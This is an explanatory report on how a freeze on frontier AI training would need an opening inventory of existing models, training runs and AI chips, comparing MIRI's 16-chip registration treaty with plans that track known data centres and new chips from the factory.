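# Accounting for existing AI models and installed computing hardware before a freeze on new training

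## What a compute freeze would limit and why it needs an opening inventory

A compute freeze is a rule that bars new training of AI models, or new AI hardware, above a set amount of computing. Neither the United States nor China, home to the leading developers, has adopted one. When such a rule takes effect, many trained models will already exist, some training jobs will be under way, and data centres will already hold millions of AI chips, which are processors specialised for training or running AI models, such as data-centre GPUs or Google's TPUs. The rule therefore needs a baseline, which is a verified inventory of these models, jobs and hardware on a stated date.

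### How chips and time add up to a model

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Developers start with random values, have the model predict the next piece of a text, compare the prediction with the real one, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this for trillions of pieces of text. This long first run is called pretraining. Developers then do further rounds of training, called post-training, to fit the model for conversation, coding or long chains of reasoning.

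A single chip would need centuries for a large training run, so developers spread the work over a cluster, thousands of chips that sit together or share a network and constantly exchange intermediate results. According to the *Summary* of verification methods from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that argues for an international halt, most chips that run AI models can also train them. This complicates any rule about training, because an owner who claims to do only inference (running finished models for users) has to show it.

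The unit for all this is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The total number of FLOP that went into a model is its training compute. FLOP/s, which looks confusingly similar in print, is the rate at which a chip performs them. The first is like a distance and the second like a speed, and the link between them is simple:

training compute = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of that rate actually used × seconds

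A 100-day training run on 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common yardstick for other chips (hence "H100-equivalents"), would use about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is roughly a third of the 10²⁵ that *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gave for the most powerful systems of 2024. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The estimate therefore assumes that the run uses 40% of that rate over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.

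Current models are much bigger. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the Berkeley statistician William Fithian estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. At the H100's rate and 40% use, 100,000 chips would perform 4 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. This is an outsider's guess, and the true figure could well be higher because newer chips are faster than an H100.

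An inspector can count the chips and look up their rated speed, but must rely on the owner's logs for the other two factors, the share of that speed used and the running time. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating the FLOP from a site's energy use instead, but concede that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations.

### Three things a freeze could limit

The first candidate is the size of a single training run. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them name figures, and all four put a ceiling on training compute. The lowest, 10²⁴ FLOP, is in MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) has 10²⁵, and the remaining two have 10²⁷. The spread matters a great deal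 in practice, as the formula shows when it runs backwards, again at 40% use:

| Ceiling on one run | Time for 1,000 H100s to reach it | Time for 100,000 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 289 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79 years | 289 days |

A limit on the size of training runs is a proxy for a ban on dangerous AI development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, acknowledges that rules would ideally ban dangerous development directly, but says nobody understands the dangers well enough to define it. The paper instead proposes showing that chips are not doing large training runs, by first excluding all hardware that could not support one, such as personal computers, and then checking the rest.

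This kind of freeze needs the longest baseline inventory. It has to list the capable chips with their sites and owners, the finished models with the compute used to train each, and the unfinished runs with the FLOP already used on each. Unfinished runs are included because the rule must settle whether a half-trained model may be completed. Finished models are included partly because, as *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) observes, limits on training are much less useful if dangerous systems already exist, and governments would then have to control inference.

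Some proposals limit the hardware itself. Two of the eight cap processing speed, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s, equivalent to 10,000 and 100,000 H100s running at their full rate. In an October 2026 working paper, more than two dozen researchers went further and proposed what they call a hardwired pause. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead, for perhaps ten years. Members of the group add in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that states would phase out the older, training-capable chips once the new ones arrived in quantity.

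That phase-out needs a baseline because controls at the factory don't cover chips that left it years ago. Fithian accepts that states would have to find and register "the vast majority" of them. The baseline for this version should therefore record chips, sites and owners above all. It also needs a list of models, because the replacement chips would run only approved models and somebody has to say which those are. It should include unfinished training runs too, for as long as the old chips stay switched on.

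The third target is computing used for AI research. This limit would cap only one use of the chips and let the others continue. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that each company log every job on its chips in GPU-hours, convert the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the split. Research that makes models more capable could then use at most 15% of the company's computing. In the paper's illustrative disclosure, such research takes 64% of a company's computing before any cap, and serving customers takes 19%.

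Checking a cap set as a percentage of a company's computing requires a baseline count of all the chips the company owns or rents, including idle ones. Suppose a company declares 100,000 H100-equivalents and uses 15,000 of them for capabilities research, which meets the cap. If it also has 20,000 undeclared chips, all used for research, the real share is 35,000 out of 120,000, or 29%. Lifland's (2026) best guess in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* is that nearly every plan to slow AI down requires auditors to verify the stock of computing as well as its use, since the obvious way to cheat is to do forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

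Lifland also argues against limiting only training runs. If researchers keep improving their algorithms while large runs are paused, the unused improvements accumulate, and the first run that regulators allow could produce a sudden jump in capability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) makes the related argument that rules built around the scale of pretraining become less effective as developers get more of their gains from other sources, such as giving a model more computing time to reason before it answers. Both arguments favour counting chips and hours over counting FLOP per run. Regulators would still need a list of existing models, because research on better reasoning usually starts from an existing model.

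### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors have long distinguished between the correctness and the completeness of a declaration, which is a state's or company's own statement of what it holds. A declaration is correct if the items it lists are as described, and complete if it lists everything the rules require.

Inspectors can check whether a declaration is correct by visiting the listed addresses, counting the chips and comparing serial numbers from a sample with the list. MIRI thinks such visits could start almost immediately with present technology, provided that governments grant access. They can't show that the declaration is complete, because undeclared sites aren't on the list. Finding one undeclared hall of chips proves a declaration incomplete, but inspectors who find none may have looked in the wrong places.

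Koopmanschap and Barten separate the same tasks without using the two words. They expect most existing chips to enter a control regime through declarations at the start. They judge that detecting the rest is the task most likely to become intractable as the forbidden amount of computing shrinks, because small facilities look like any other building. If detection fails, monitors will know only about the chips that owners choose to declare.

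Fithian is more relaxed about it. AI chips are expensive capital goods, he argues, and a business that buys $10 million worth of them will tell the tax office in order to claim the deductions. Besides, an evader who wanted to push past the current frontier would have to divert an enormous fleet for months while pretending to use it for something else. (The tax argument is good for companies and weaker for a government that hides its own chips.)

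These two views conflict less than they seem to, because they assume different limits. A thousand hidden H100s would break a 10²⁴ limit within a month but would hardly matter under a 10²⁷ limit. A stricter limit therefore requires a far more thorough search for the baseline. Hidden sites too small to break the limit alone could still matter, because an owner might link several of them into one job, a tactic that MIRI expects monitoring of large sites to encourage. Better algorithms also reduce the computing that a dangerous model requires, so a gap that seemed harmless in the first year of a freeze may not be harmless in the fifth.

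### What goes wrong without a baseline

Suppose a company finishes a new model in the fourth month of a freeze and claims to have had it all along. If nobody recorded which models the company held on the opening date, along with a digital fingerprint of each (a short code computed from the parameters, which changes when they change), investigators have nothing to compare the new model with. Unfinished training runs create a similar problem. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training and can resume from any of them, so a company could secretly continue a run that was 30% complete at the deadline and present the result as an old model. Post-training raises a milder version of the same problem. MIRI's draft caps it separately, at 10²³ FLOP, and inspectors need to know which model the work began with to apply that cap.

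Inspectors can tell that a chip is missing only if it was counted earlier. If a site declared 10,000 chips and inspectors later find 9,200, the owner has to explain whether the other 800 were sold, broken or moved. An opening count also saves work later. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if authorities track every new chip into a monitored site, they need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement begins. However, a chip missed in the opening count stays outside the system until someone happens to find it or it wears out.

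### Why the question became topical in 2026

In late July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), including chief executives. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They did not ask for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

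By the end of November, some laboratories had moved from tools to limits on development. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common thresholds that developers would promise not to cross until they could monitor their models better. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but he named no figure. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that his company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* also reports that he still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.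 None of this amounts to a compute freeze, and the only public evidence of Anthropic's delay is Amodei's statement.

At the end of September, President Trump announced voluntary safety standards with technology executives but also repeated his support for rapid expansion of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026). That expansion would add to the hardware a baseline has to cover. Days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on advanced AI, which was to meet by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's agenda for the talks in Shenzhen, as reported in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, covered the testing of advanced models, human control and a channel for reporting serious incidents,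 but not counting chips. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect comprehensive governance talks. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, still wants the US government to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures.

### Where the disagreement lies

MIRI and its allies would first find and register every large cluster. A less demanding plan is to count the data centres already known and focus on tracking new chips from the factory. Others would start from company reports and governments' existing legal powers. Some would not attempt an inventory at all, because they expect it to fail or do harm.

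The choice between these positions depends largely on factual questions. How much AI hardware is installed, and how precisely can anyone count it? Could searchers find hardware that owners do not declare? Which existing models belong on the register, and how would an inspector establish how much compute was used to train each one? Arms-control treaties have also started with inventories, covering missiles, chemical weapons and nuclear material. How accurate were those first declarations? And how can the register be kept current once chips move, break and change hands?

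## The case for finding and registering every large cluster first

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains the most demanding plan for an opening inventory. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI first published this draft treaty in November 2025. Each member state would find every cluster above a fairly small size, register them all within 120 days, and move the chips to sites that foreign inspectors can visit. MIRI envisages a deal between the United States and China that other countries join later. The authors believe the scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but concede that the political will is missing.

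### Why old chips matter when new ones keep coming

The authors argue that existing chips are worth finding because the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever share of the world's stock they make up. This is their reply to the objection that the search isn't worth the trouble. According to that objection, factories make more chips every year, so today's stock will soon be a small fraction of the total, and monitoring only new chips would eventually cover nearly everything.

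Suppose, for illustration, that the world has 10 million H100-equivalents and monitors miss 100,000 of them, or 1%. If the stock then grows to 100 million and monitors track every new chip, the hidden share falls to 0.1%, but the same 100,000 chips can still complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's limit, in about three hours.

This argument seems right up to a point, but it weakens over time. By the paper's own estimate, an AI chip lasts a few years, so a hidden stock that its owner can't replenish will shrink. The old chips matter most in the first years of a freeze, when a hidden project would also have the best chance of overtaking everyone else.

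The paper rejects two easier ways to bring old chips under control. Governments could invite owners to submit their chips voluntarily, but some would refuse, and China and the United States would each assume the other was holding chips back. Chip makers could instead send out a firmware update that reports each chip's location, but owners can decline an update, and today's chips probably couldn't withstand tampering by a state.

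Better controls built into the chips may come later, but the search for clusters comes first. The authors cite a 2024 report by Onni Aarne and colleagues, who estimated that it would take two to five years to develop controls that would hold up against a competent state that fears getting caught. The authors themselves think engineers could retrofit old chips in one or two years, but only if somebody is already tracking them.

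### What counts as a large cluster

The draft covers any set of AI chips with a combined speed above 16 H100-equivalents, or 15,840 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. A "large" cluster is therefore large for a private person, but very small for a frontier developer.

Chips form a set if they meet any one of three tests:

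- They are in the same place.
- The links between separate machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total.
- They work jointly on a task over any network.

The first test stops an owner from unplugging a few cables and claiming to have two small clusters. Its threshold is 25 gigabits per second because internet connections outside data centres are slower than that. The third test covers chips spread over several buildings, but it only helps if somebody notices that they are working together. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so two servers in one building hold exactly 16 chips and fall outside the rule, while adding a third brings all 24 under it.

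The November 2025 definition has no separate test for memory. Training needs a lot of fast memory, but the draft treats speed as the more relevant measure. Elsewhere, it lists memory among the features monitors could use to tell AI chips from other chips at the factory.

The definition doesn't make clear exactly which hardware counts. The draft also includes hardware that wasn't designed for AI if someone can effectively repurpose it, and it leaves the precise wording to an annex that nobody has written. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so roughly 50 to 160 good gaming computers in one room would match 16 H100s. The treaty might therefore cover an animation studio.

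For each covered cluster, the register must give the location, the type and number of chips, any serial numbers or other identifiers, and the connections between the chips. The connections help show what a cluster could be used for, because training with the algorithms of 2025 needs much faster links than inference does. Broken chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. Every government must send its register to the Coalition Technical Body, the inspectorate that the treaty would create, and keep it up to date.

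The register provides a baseline for hardware but not for finished models, which the draft handles through a separate cap on post-training.

### Where the number 16 comes from

The authors chose 16 partly by working out how long a small cluster would need to break the training limits. They assume that the owner trains in 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 performs about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and gets half of that rate in practice:

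16 chips × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

Training runs above 10²² FLOP require approval and monitoring, and the draft bans those above 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen unregistered chips running continuously at their combined full speed of 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would reach the lower limit in about 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. Reaching the upper limit would take a hundred times as long, or about two years.

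These assumptions favour the cheat, as they should. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40% use, the same chips would need 18 days and five years. The draft counts the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so an owner can't halve the total by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

The threshold of 16 chips, however, protects the ban on large new models far better than it protects the ban on improving old ones. Sixteen chips can reach MIRI's post-training cap of 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, so a person who downloads an open-weight model could break the cap on hardware that never has to be registered. The threshold would have to be 1.6 chips to give this cap the same two-year margin.

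### The order of the search

Appendix D of the draft sets out a schedule that starts with the biggest clusters. The times below use the same assumed rate.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
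| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

For clusters of 10,000 chips or fewer, the last two columns almost match. A cluster of 1,000 chips that begins a forbidden training run on the first day needs 12 days to finish it, and the authorities are due to find the cluster by day 10. A cluster of 100 chips needs 117 days, and the authorities are due to find it by day 100. If the search keeps to schedule, it therefore finds each of these clusters shortly before the run is complete.

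The match holds only for the smallest cluster in each group. One with 9,900 chips also has until day 10, and by then it could have performed about 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than eight times the limit. That is a real hole, but a bounded one. It is still less than the training compute of GPT-4, which MIRI names as the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP. (An owner who secretly joined several such clusters could do more.)

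On day 1 every owner of a covered cluster must report it. National officials and international inspectors go to the largest data centres and use aerial surveillance to help make sure that no chips leave. The sites keep serving customers during this time. By day 10 investigators should have worked through the sales records of server makers and interviewed people who build and maintain data centres. By day 100 they should have reached start-ups and research organisations. They then have until the end of the second year to find the clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

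The schedule requires long preparation before day 1. It assumes that, before the treaty takes effect, governments are already watching the clusters above 1,000 chips, have trained the staff and have prepared secure buildings.

Apart from urgency, the reason for going from large to small is that most chips are in a few very big places. The authors assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, the pattern often used to describe wealth, in which a small minority holds most of the total. They fitted theirs to a data set of AI supercomputers that Konstantin Pilz and colleagues compiled. If the smallest covered cluster has 16 chips, the distribution has this form:

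share of clusters larger than x = (16/x)ᵃ

share of chips in clusters larger than x = (16/x)ᵃ⁻¹

The exponent in the second line is smaller by one, so the share of chips falls much more slowly than the share of clusters as x grows. With an illustrative value of a = 1.1, fewer than one cluster in a thousand would exceed 10,000 chips, but those few would hold 53% of all the chips. Clusters above 1,000 chips would be about 1% of the total and hold 66% of the chips, and clusters above 100 would be 13% and hold 83%. Inspectors would be watching more than half of the hardware on the first day. After day 100, they would still have to find 87% of the clusters, which would hold the last 17% of the chips.

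The top of this curve is believable because the largest sites are known and enormous. The bottom is less reliable, because a data set of supercomputers is little help in estimating how many 20-chip clusters exist, and a public data set will miss clusters that somebody is hiding.

The schedule also seems to conflict with Article V of the treaty, which requires each state to locate, register and consolidate all covered clusters within 120 days, whereas the appendix gives the smallest ones until year 2. The most likely way to reconcile the two is that the register at day 120 contains whatever clusters owners have reported, and the authorities spend the rest of the two years looking for owners who did not report theirs. The first register might then be largely correct, but nobody could claim it was complete.

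The paper acknowledges that working in stages gives states more opportunity to hide chips and set up secret data centres. A government with an unreported cluster of 5,000 chips could use the first ten days to split it into 313 groups of 16 or fewer. The draft forbids this, but inspectors would have to prove that the groups had once been a single cluster. Still, it is hard to see an alternative, because no inspectorate can visit every building on the first day. The appendix limits the risk by staging only the search. The duty to report applies to everyone at once, so an owner found on day 90 can't claim that the deadline was day 100.

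### Moving the chips into monitored sites

Registration alone would not be enough under the proposal, which also calls for keeping the covered chips in sites that are few enough to monitor and easy to reach, for instance within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights. Given the weak security of present chips, the proposal presents this as the only feasible option short of destroying all existing ones.

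This would change little for the biggest owners. A data centre with more than 10,000 chips can usually stay where it is once engineers have fitted it with cameras and tamper-evident equipment. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 chips would move to a larger site. The appendix gives no general rule for those in between. Owners keep their chips in both cases and may still use them for permitted work, such as running older models. Those whose machines have moved would connect remotely, as cloud customers do now.

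The authors consider this a light burden because cloud computing is already common, though a university group that tinkers with its own servers may disagree. To ease the burden, governments could buy chips outright or offer cheap electricity to owners who bring them in. They could also pay a reduced price for broken chips so that nobody repairs them in secret. In the United States, the government could also compel a sale under eminent domain, which requires it to pay fair compensation.

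Time is a bigger problem than money. The authors think states could locate large data centres within days or weeks, but acknowledge that moving the chips could take longer because someone may first have to build space for them. The 120-day deadline for consolidation therefore looks optimistic. The authors have also softened their rule against housing AI chips in the same building as ordinary computers. Mixed sites are harder to check, but they are so common today that separating the two kinds of hardware might cost more than it is worth.

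Consolidation also matters militarily, because if a state breaks the agreement and races ahead, the others can disable a few known sites more easily than thousands of scattered ones. MIRI confirms that the treaty would permit narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods fail. MIRI sees this as a deterrent, but the register would also serve as a list of targets, which gives military leaders a reason to leave sites off it.

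### Searching at home and checking abroad

The plan involves two jobs with different opponents. One is domestic discovery, in which a government looks for chips that companies and individuals in its own country have failed to report. The government can make reporting compulsory, demand sales records, interview technicians, send in the police and even pose as a buyer on the black market. These powers are formidable against a private owner, and it is reasonable to expect that they would uncover most of the chips that matter.

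International verification has to establish whether that government searched honestly. The government itself may be hiding clusters, and it controls the police and the records, so other states must rely on their own intelligence services, spot checks of sales records, visits, and people who are willing to talk. The paper rates payments to owners as very useful for finding small clusters at home but of limited use for checking on another state, and it rates whistleblowers the other way round. No subsidy will persuade a secret state project to register, but one of its technicians might talk if offered asylum abroad.

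They concede that the whole process may not give enough assurance if a country deliberately undermines its own search. They estimate that between 100,000 and one million H100s may already have reached China through the black market. Even 100,000 of them, gathered in one place, would be enough to complete a forbidden training run in under three hours, and the chipmaker's sales records wouldn't show where they ended up.

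The draft offers challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. The host country must grant access within 24 hours, and each country can face at most 20 inspections a year. But the Executive Council has to approve every inspection, and MIRI describes a council that initially consists of the United States and China and decides unanimously. Either could therefore veto an inspection on its own soil. A veto would arouse suspicion, and both countries would keep spying on each other. Even so, challenge inspections are weakest against a hidden project run by one of the two leading powers, which is the case where the register most depends on them.

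Countries that don't sign the agreement would have no duty to register anything. MIRI argues that it can work without them, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could deter and detect projects elsewhere. This argument is more plausible for chips not yet sold than for chips already in a non-member's data centres, which would be missing from the register.

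### How much depends on the 10²⁴ limit

The authors describe their numbers as best guesses that need further study, and most of them depend on the guess about how much training compute to allow. If the authors allowed training up to 10²⁵ FLOP and kept the two-year margin, the size limit for unregistered clusters could rise from 16 to 160 chips. At 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest ceiling among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, it could rise to 16,000. The search would then be more or less over on day 1, because the only sites left to register would be too big to hide. The long search for small clusters follows from how much training compute the authors consider dangerous, which is a question about models rather than hardware.

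They deliberately set the limit low. When they chose it in August 2025, it was slightly below the training compute of models near the state of the art, such as DeepSeek-V3 with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They expect models under the limit to be safe with current algorithms, and want a buffer in case algorithms improve. A critic could answer that much larger models already exist and have not caused a catastrophe. If GPT-6 Astra took 4 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as Fithian's estimate of its chips implies, 16 H100s would need 800 to 1,200 years to repeat the run, and they don't have enough memory for it anyway. The critic could therefore object to burdening a university lab over a cluster that small.

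The best reply is that algorithms keep getting more efficient. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that the FLOP needed for a given level of capability fall to a third each year. At that pace, a tenfold margin would last just over two years. Progress can also come in jumps. The same researchers credit a single invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving.

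This reply creates another difficulty, because smaller clusters are harder to find. According to the paper, clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and those of 10,000 are probably fairly easy. It is unclear how hard it would be to find clusters of 1,000, and the search is expected to become quite difficult below 100. The paper sets the threshold at 16 chips partly because a lower one would be even harder to enforce, but it allows that the threshold may have to drop to 8, the number of chips in one standard server. If algorithms kept improving at the historical rate, the threshold would have to fall from 16 to about 5 after one year and below 2 after two. Each cut would require a new search for clusters that previously did not have to be registered.

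For this reason the draft pairs the register with a ban on research into more efficient training. States need to search for large clusters only once, as long as the ban holds. If it fails, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be capable of the prohibited training, and the authors doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

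## The case for counting known data centres and following new chips from the factory

Most of the searching in MIRI's 16-chip plan is for small clusters, which hold a minor share of the chips. A less demanding plan leaves out small clusters, such as two dozen old GPUs in a university basement. Under this plan, owners declare their large data centres, inspectors check what the chips there are used for, and authorities follow each new chip from the factory to its destruction.

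*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) works out the checks that such a plan would need, though it covers rules on large-scale AI in general rather than a freeze. It uses "large-scale" to mean work that thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. Three thousand H100s running for three months at 40% utilisation would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, so the checks suit a ceiling at or above that level better than MIRI's 10²⁴.

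The proposal leaves out smaller clusters because checking them would require more precise methods and intrude on modest computer rooms and even home PCs. The threshold might be set as high as hundreds of thousands of chips, since frontier developers were already near that scale in early 2025.

### Four claims to confirm

Baker and colleagues divide the task into four claims about each owner:

- Its account of what its chips did is accurate.
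- The work it declared complies with the rules.
- Its declared sites did no other large-scale work.
- It has no undeclared large-scale clusters.

If all four claims are true, a large violation is impossible. Confirming only three achieves little, because a cheat will make whichever claim is hardest to check the false one. If inspectors would catch 95% of false accounts but only 30% of hidden clusters, they have about a 30% chance of catching a careful cheat.

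An owner could also split a violation, doing half the forbidden work at a declared site and half at a hidden one, so that neither half counts as large. One suggested safeguard is to inspect for clusters smaller than the rule's limit. If the rule concerns clusters of 4,000 chips, inspectors would look for anything above 2,000, inside and outside the declared sites.

To establish a baseline, owners would declare what hardware they have, which gives the opening count of chips, and what they use it for, including the models they trained and the data and code behind them. The declarations of use are far more sensitive because they contain most of what a rival would want to steal. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that computers trusted by both sides analyse this material and release little more than a verdict. They worry less about the list of sites, since the United States and the Soviet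 Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite the risk of attack.

### Accounting for the work at a known site

Confirming that a declared site did no other large-scale work requires accounting for how its chips' time was used, a process called compute accounting. A site with 10,000 chips has 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. Suppose the owner declares 200,000 chip-days for serving customers, 60,000 for permitted post-training and 30,000 when chips were idle or broken. That leaves 10,000 chip-days to explain, equivalent to about 333 chips working all month.

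The owner could hide undeclared work by exaggerating how much computing the declared jobs used, so inspectors also need to know how much each job should take. They would re-run randomly chosen pieces of the declared work on trusted chips to check whether the results match. Sensors on the owner's chips would record power use and other physical signals. A declared job that ran suspiciously slowly, or a supposedly idle chip that drew full power, would suggest that something else was running.

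These measurements have a margin of error, and a small percentage of a huge site's computing is still a lot. If inspectors can account for the work of 100,000 H100s only to within 5%, the owner could hide the output of 5,000. At 40% use, those chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in six days and 10²⁵ in 58 days, but would need about 16 years to reach 10²⁷. A small undeclared fraction would be a major concern under a strict ceiling, and Baker and colleagues accept that methods relying on outside sensors work best where it isn't.

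### The six layers and how far they are independent

The authors group their methods into six layers, which they consider largely independent. They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | What it does | Can it work with chips already installed? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip signs a record of the work it does | Only if it has secure enough features; otherwise owners may have to replace it |
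| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | Weaker versions can; the strongest need redesigned hardware next to the chip |
| Physical sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and trusted chips re-run samples of the work | Yes, once somebody has made and fitted the sensors |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | Yes |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Yes |
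| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Yes |

Several layers of detection catch more violations when they fail independently. Three layers that each have a 50% chance of catching a violation will together catch 87.5% of violations if their failures are unrelated. If the same trick defeats all three, they catch 50%, the same as a single layer.

The claim that the verification layers are independent is fairly convincing for declared sites. A flaw in a chip's security features won't make a power meter from another supplier give a false reading, and neither device affects whether an engineer decides to reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues add that a state trying to defeat the technical layers would need people to design flaws or tamper with chips, and any of those people could inform on it.

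The case is less convincing for old chips at hidden sites, which are the main gap in this kind of baseline. One technical approach to hidden clusters is to lock chips or whole servers so that they cannot do forbidden work, but the authors concede that locking chips requires someone to find the chip factories first, and perhaps the older clusters too. The other is to track chips throughout their lives. The authors admit that existing chips "would be a challenge", although investigators could perhaps confirm the location and owner of many of them retroactively. The search for hidden stocks of old chips therefore depends mostly on the three layers that rely on people.

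Whistleblowers, interviews and foreign spies can easily fail together, because a government that runs its secret project with a small, carefully vetted and closely watched team protects itself against all three. So far, such teams have been hard to keep small. The public credits for GPT-4 list 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff, and those for Google's first Gemini models list 1,254. But as AI systems take over engineering work, fewer people need to know about a project, and Baker and colleagues warn that this would weaken all three methods.

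### What works now and what needs new equipment

In July 2025 Harack, Trager and colleagues, a group led from Oxford, published *Verification for International AI Governance*, a broader survey of possible agreements. For each type, they assessed whether states could verify it today and whether they could after five years of serious effort. They found that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, including a limit on training, but could after those five years. They also found that states can already verify agreements to pool AI resources for a shared goal and, with some political limits, agreements to share chips or knowledge about risks.

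Existing methods cover part of a baseline. According to Harack and colleagues, states can already learn the broad shape of each other's activities by their own means, including how much they are investing in computing and power supply. But they can't reliably learn the details of what the computers do, so they could draw up a rough list of large data centres long before they could verify a rule about training inside them.

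Closing that gap requires new equipment. In one scheme that Harack and colleagues describe, engineers would install devices built only for verification in the data centres. The parties would also set up a shared data centre, which each of them had checked, to test confidential material without revealing it. Harack and colleagues think such a system could exist within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

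Baker and colleagues likewise expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The programme they describe involves either making and installing millions of sensors or replacing insecure chips, and they estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. Research funding was far smaller. They counted $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of devices and expected another $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for verification and related hardware.

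Harack and colleagues make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, as a precaution rather than a forecast, including that developers will be able to train large models across many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. In that case, the rules must cover small data centres too. A baseline that counts only large sites would miss clusters that could together do a forbidden run, and following individual chips would become more important than counting buildings.

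### A directory of chip owners

The plan would track new chips through a directory that records who owns each one. Yonadav Shavit proposed such a directory in 2023 as part of a scheme to monitor large training runs. Baker and colleagues don't consider a chip-by-chip register strictly necessary, since owners could declare whole clusters instead, but they think it would make checking easier. Inspectors would verify the owners and locations of a random sample of chips, from manufacture to destruction, and could exempt people who own only a few.

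Random sampling makes the directory cheap to check. If an owner has diverted a share f of its listed chips and inspectors ask to see n of them, chosen at random, the chance that they notice is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If an owner has diverted 5% of its chips, 60 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If it has diverted 1%, reaching the same chance takes about 300 checks. These numbers hardly change with the size of a large fleet, so 300 checks would be almost as informative for a million chips as for 50,000.

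The test works only if each chip has an identity that nobody can copy. A printed serial number fails because an owner could move the label from a smuggled chip to a broken one. A secret key inside the chip is better. The inspector sends a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and anyone can check the signature against a public record without learning the key.

Sampling also tests only the chips listed in the directory. The manufacturer's records can supply that list for new chips before the first owner can hide any, but for chips sold years ago the directory has to start from old sales records and owners' declarations. It will therefore be much more reliable for chips made after it opens than for the existing chips that a baseline has to count.

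### How a chip can show where it is

Inspecting chips in person in dozens of countries is slow, so several proposals would have the chips report their own location. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, explains the leading method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A trusted "landmark server" at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. The server measures how long the reply takes.

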